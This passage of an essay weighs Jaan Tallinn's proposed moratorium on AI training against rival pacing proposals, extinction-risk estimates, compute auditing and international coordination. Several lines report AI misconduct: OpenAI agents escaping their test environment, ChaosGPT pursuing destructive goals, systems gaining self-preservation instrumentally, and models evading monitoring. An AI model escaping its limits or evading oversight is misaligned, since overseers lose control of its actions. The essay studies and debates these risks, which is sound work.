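The marketing theory fits the dates poorly, because Legg was talking about extinction in 2011 and Altman in 2015, long before either had a chatbot to sell. A company trying to impress investors also wouldn't normally let a senior employee announce that it has no plan for controlling its future product. Recruitment is a subtler and more plausible motive. Labs want to hire researchers who take the danger seriously, and a chief executive who laughed at it would find that harder, so leaders have a reason to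 mention the risk often, however likely they privately think it is.

Public estimates can also be lower than the speaker's own view. The press usually quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, as putting the existential risk at 10 to 20%. In June 2024 he said that he actually thought it was more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Deferring to colleagues is reasonable, but it means that similar public estimates may reflect less independent judgement than they appear to.

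People who think AI might kill everybody keep building it mostly because of the race, and because each lab believes it is safer than its rivals. Tallinn thinks a minority have another reason. Asked on Manifold about rumours of a "successionist death cult" inside the big labs, he said that the field attracts people who would welcome a successor to humanity, and that it was reasonable to assume they made up 10 or 15%. His example was a fairly well-known researcher who had told him not to worry because humans are a "disposable species", and who, as far as Tallinn could tell, was content for that to include his own children.

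The percentage is a guess, and one anecdote does little to support it, but the attitude does exist. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI labs, wrote in June 2025 that AIs taking humanity's place would be bad for existing people but would "not be a total moral catastrophe". Someone with this view wouldn't see a high probability of human extinction as a reason to stop work, so their estimate of it, even if sincere, isn't a warning.

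### The case that the risk is tiny

LeCun is the best-known dissenter. According to Chace, he was confident in 2023 that superintelligence was nowhere near, and Tallinn said he knew of no valid argument for that position. Chace also noted that by then most sceptics thought human-level AI was decades away, rather than centuries away or impossible. Their timing looks worse now, given what Axios described as the past year's "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research.

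LeCun's stronger argument is that even a very intelligent machine would have no built-in desire to preserve itself, since people evolved that desire and engineers need not give it to a machine. Tallinn replied to Labenz that somebody would. He said that "a fraction of humanity has a death wish" and pointed to ChaosGPT, an experiment from that spring in which someone gave an AI agent destructive goals.

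This answer covers malicious users better than it covers accidents during training. Häggström summarises a more general reply, which is that nobody has to install self-preservation, because a capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep running and gather resources to reach it. The disagreement is therefore about whether training produces systems that pursue goals so single-mindedly. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July got past limits that people had set, which counts against the idea that AI will simply stay where it is put, but doesn't show that the agents cared about surviving. If LeCun is right about motives, the risk per run could be far below 1%, and the total risk from even a hundred more runs might be very small.

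### Tallinn's own number

Tallinn has become more careful about his own estimate. In April 2023 he told The Cognitive Revolution that if the world couldn't constrain large training runs, "then we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction. Three years later he guessed 80%, but that was for a world in which he had given up this work, so the figure isn't comparable with Amodei's 25% or Hubinger's 10%. By December he was telling the BBC that AI could cause human extinction, but we can't tell from the 80% what he thinks the odds are now.

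Tallinn fears that a plain numerical estimate of the danger could be self-fulfilling, but Pichai has argued almost the reverse. He said in June 2025 that if the danger became high enough, all of humanity would unite to reduce it, and that this made him optimistic. He didn't explain how humanity would do this while companies like his own were racing.

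## What outside coordination would have to do

Tallinn has backed three public demands for a halt since 2023. They differ in what would stop, for how long, and who would do the stopping.

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs for an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

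Tallinn told Manifold that the letter was meant to give society time to react to the new models. He said the organisers debated the deadline and included one partly to make it "very legible" that no pause is feasible without government intervention. He said this three years after the labs had ignored the letter, so it could be hindsight, but the letter's clause about governments was there from the start, which supports his account.

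The second demand, a short statement in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The ban had no end date, and nobody specified how to tell when scientists or the public agreed. It also left open the danger Tallinn describes, because a lab could go on training larger models until one turned out to be superintelligent, and by then the experiment he fears would already have happened.

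His third demand is a temporary halt to the training of new models. In December 2026 he told the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg that AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". He wants governments to impose the halt, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026). Existing models could stay in use while governments and researchers develop stronger safeguards and study the risks. If AI is not kept under human control, he said, he expects "extinction in the next few years". Reports of the interview do not specify how long the halt would last, what test would end it or below what size training could continue. The 2023 letter was more precise about the length and the size limit.

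### Who could impose a halt

In April, Tallinn explained what holds back each of the four players in his game. The companies can't stop alone. The US government is the most powerful player but "deeply conflicted", because almost all its economic and competitive advantage comes from the companies it would have to restrain. Chinese officials say reasonable, "adult" things about AI, but he can't tell what lies behind them. The rest of the world is "asleep at the wheel".

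Tallinn thinks the rest of the world has a lot of unused bargaining power, since it has the vast majority of people and economic resources. If it were as alarmed about AI as Denmark was about American threats to annex Greenland, he said, the situation would change quickly. Roughly four in five people do live outside the United States and China, but those two countries produce about two-fifths of the world's output and have most of the computing power for training frontier models. Other countries' strongest leverage may be the chip industry. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips.

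For some years Tallinn tried to persuade legislators, directly or through the Future of Life Institute. That "hasn't gone far with this US administration", he said, so he now wants to create popular demand for rules, which would make it easier for politicians to act. But AI isn't on people's minds. He said people in the West typically say AI is bad when asked about it, but don't mention it when asked what is bad.

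People who do worry about AI mostly worry about their jobs. Some campaigners would appeal to that fear, but Tallinn thinks people should say what they are actually worried about. He also has a practical reason not to campaign on jobs. His moratorium would leave existing models in use, so it would do little for a translator whose employer is already replacing staff with AI. Voters who are angry about jobs might win limits on using AI but not on training it, which is the opposite of what Tallinn wants.

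### Cloning and nuclear weapons

Tallinn cites human cloning and nuclear weapons as examples of people resisting a technology with strong forces behind it. He told Manifold that it is easy to imagine profitable cloning companies, but "we just didn't do it". The physicist Leo Szilard thought nuclear physics was leading the world to grief, but people worked hard to stop the weapons from spreading. Tallinn concedes that these cases were easier in some ways.

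Human cloning was much easier to restrain than AI development. Many countries banned it, though the United Nations managed only a non-binding declaration in 2005. There were few customers, and a cloned baby gives its makers no advantage over a rival, so a country that gives up cloning loses almost nothing if its neighbour carries on. Labs and governments believe they would lose a great deal by falling behind in AI.

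Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because they do give their owners power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, fewer than many people had feared. But it mainly held back newcomers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads until the world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Non-proliferation is therefore a better model for limiting frontier AI to a few labs than for making those labs stop.

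The bans on nuclear testing, which Tallinn didn't mention, are more like his moratorium. A country that stops testing keeps the weapons it has but finds it harder to develop new ones. The 1996 treaty banning all tests never came into force, yet in the quarter-century after 1998 only North Korea tested a weapon. Seismometers helped because they can detect an underground explosion from the other side of the world, so governments didn't have to trust each other. Training is harder to detect. Satellites can find a large data centre, but under Tallinn's terms it would still be running to serve customers, which looks much the same from outside as training a new model.

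### What to measure

A binding limit needs a quantity to measure, a way to check compliance and a penalty for violations. In late 2026 the labs were still arguing about what to measure.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure called perplexity. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and perplexity measures how well it does this, with lower numbers meaning better predictions. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over a test text, where p is the probability it gave each correct next piece, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

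In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a single process. He wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. He published OpenAI's own curve as a first step, although it gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

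Perplexity has stayed useful for years while other tests have stopped being informative. This matters because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in return, but made three objections to using pretraining loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train it to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored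 149, despite GPT-4.5's lower loss, about 0.876 against 0.902 according to Dina. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that a lab can easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately but might miss subtler manipulation.

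The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs into more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan's figures are a convincing case against capping loss alone. But Pachocki had himself named progress outside pretraining as a weakness and asked for other measurements too, so the two men disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, and those researchers could build smarter systems despite the cap. That is a more worrying point for anyone who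 shares Tallinn's fears, though Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap as a standard that the labs could improve.

Limits on computing power may miss many of a frontier lab's models. A co-founder of Anthropic said that most of the company's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Dina. A threshold at that level, like the one in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would not cover them.

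A moratorium avoids the argument about where to set the limit, because the limit is zero, but someone still has to define "training". If the halt covered only pretraining, a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1 might have been legal.

### Speed limits and a full stop

Amodei wants to slow the feedback loop without halting it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a first step, and the law he proposes would require one of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

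Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares the race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. He assumes that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, which he considers optimistic. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add 12 weeks in total. The waits under the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months, a more serious delay that would still only postpone the same outcome.

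| Proposal | What it limits | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn's moratorium | Training of new models | Use of existing models |
| Pachocki's common limits | Training past agreed levels of perplexity and other measures | Training below those levels |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for AI research, for a set time | Training, and research with older models |

Tallinn's proposal is the strictest, but it has a gap that Amodei's rule partly covers. If existing models stay in use, they could presumably keep helping researchers find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, meaning progress that labs have discovered but not yet used. If research doubled training efficiency every year, the first run after a two-year halt would get four times as much out of the same chips. A rival could also steal the new methods during the halt.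 Larsen and colleagues don't think this makes a slowdown pointless, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from faster progress later. But a moratorium that didn't restrict research would have to be lifted very carefully.

### Checking and punishing

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log everything their chips do, so that auditors can check what share of each company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They admit that the basic version isn't robust enough against cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors.

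An error of 6% hardly matters for a cut from 66% to 20%, but it matters a great deal when the limit is zero. A lab with a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could finish a secret run of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days if it could hide 6% of its computing power. Tallinn's moratorium would therefore need better inspection than a slowdown would, or a rule that hidden training of any size is a serious offence.

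Auditors also need to know what counts as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield (2026) note in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest definition would include all work by AI companies. They prefer a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and outside access to models, and in doubtful cases they would rather include too much than too little. If, as Tallinn believes, safety research can also make models more capable, those cases could be hard to judge.

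Anthropic has started to publish some of the information that outside coordination would need. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. These disclosures are useful, but they are voluntary, and the company could stop making them.

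Penalties have had the least attention. Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a lab had crossed a limit. In the earlier example of two labs, if each loses 20 in a catastrophe, an expected penalty of more than 3 makes stopping the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 6, more than the 5 a lab wins when both race. Such a fine would be enormous for companies of this size, and a government might find it simpler to cut off their chips or electricity.

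### Whether China would join

Tallinn expects the objection "But China". He replies that a halt does need international coordination, and that the Chinese are open to it, "in their words at least". China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but didn't oblige any country to limit training.

Hsu, who had just visited researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, told Tallinn that they took the prospect of human-level AI less seriously than Americans did. He also thought Beijing would find it easier than Washington to restrain its companies, because everyone there expects the government to regulate them. Tallinn agreed, which is why Chinese companies aren't a separate player in his game. Both men assume that China's leaders can be convinced of the danger, but neither offered much evidence that they have been. Tallinn thinks the people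 in a position to talk to China need to take AI seriously themselves first.

Amodei writes that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Tallinn largely relies on for his own timelines. He would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

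An American pause might give China less of an opening than critics fear, because Chinese labs depend on foreign chips. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and in November 2026 it also tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to chips abroad entirely. But because of these controls, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that a joint halt was meant to preserve an American lead rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

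### Who would gain from a halt

The BBC also reported the suspicion that big developers call for rules to protect their lead. Tallinn's moratorium is more open to this objection than the milder proposals, because it would freeze the ranking of the labs, letting the leaders go on selling their models while stopping newcomers from training better ones. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market, which is a good reason not to let the company write the rules.

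According to Lawfare, Amodei repeatedly says regulation should reduce the burden on small companies away from the frontier. This helps a start-up that builds products on other people's models, but not one that is about to catch up with Anthropic. Any effective limit on frontier development protects the labs already at the frontier. If the danger is as large as Tallinn believes, a limit is worthwhile despite this, and governments could recover some of what those labs gain by taxing their profits. Karpf himself argues that regulation can change what the market rewards.

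Other critics think the warnings are exaggerated. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Another critic, Giansiracusa, says that the growing share of code written by AI shows only that the technology is helpful. He is right that this share doesn't measure how fast research is progressing. But his forecast that things may or may not speed up is a weak argument against preparing the means to stop. It is a better argument against imposing a complete halt now. For that, Tallinn needs people to accept that the danger is both large and close.

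### What governments have done

Tallinn told the BBC that policymakers were becoming more aware of the risks but had done little about them. He welcomed one exception, the American government's decision to block the release of an Anthropic model. Reports of the interview don't include the model's name or the legal power the government used. The decision suggests that the government can overrule a frontier lab when it wants to, which is more than Tallinn gave it credit for in April. But it applied to the model's release and didn't limit training.

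On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has not proposed a halt to training, but independent checks could supply some of the inspection that a moratorium would need. The G20 also includes the United States, China and many of the countries Tallinn describes as asleep.
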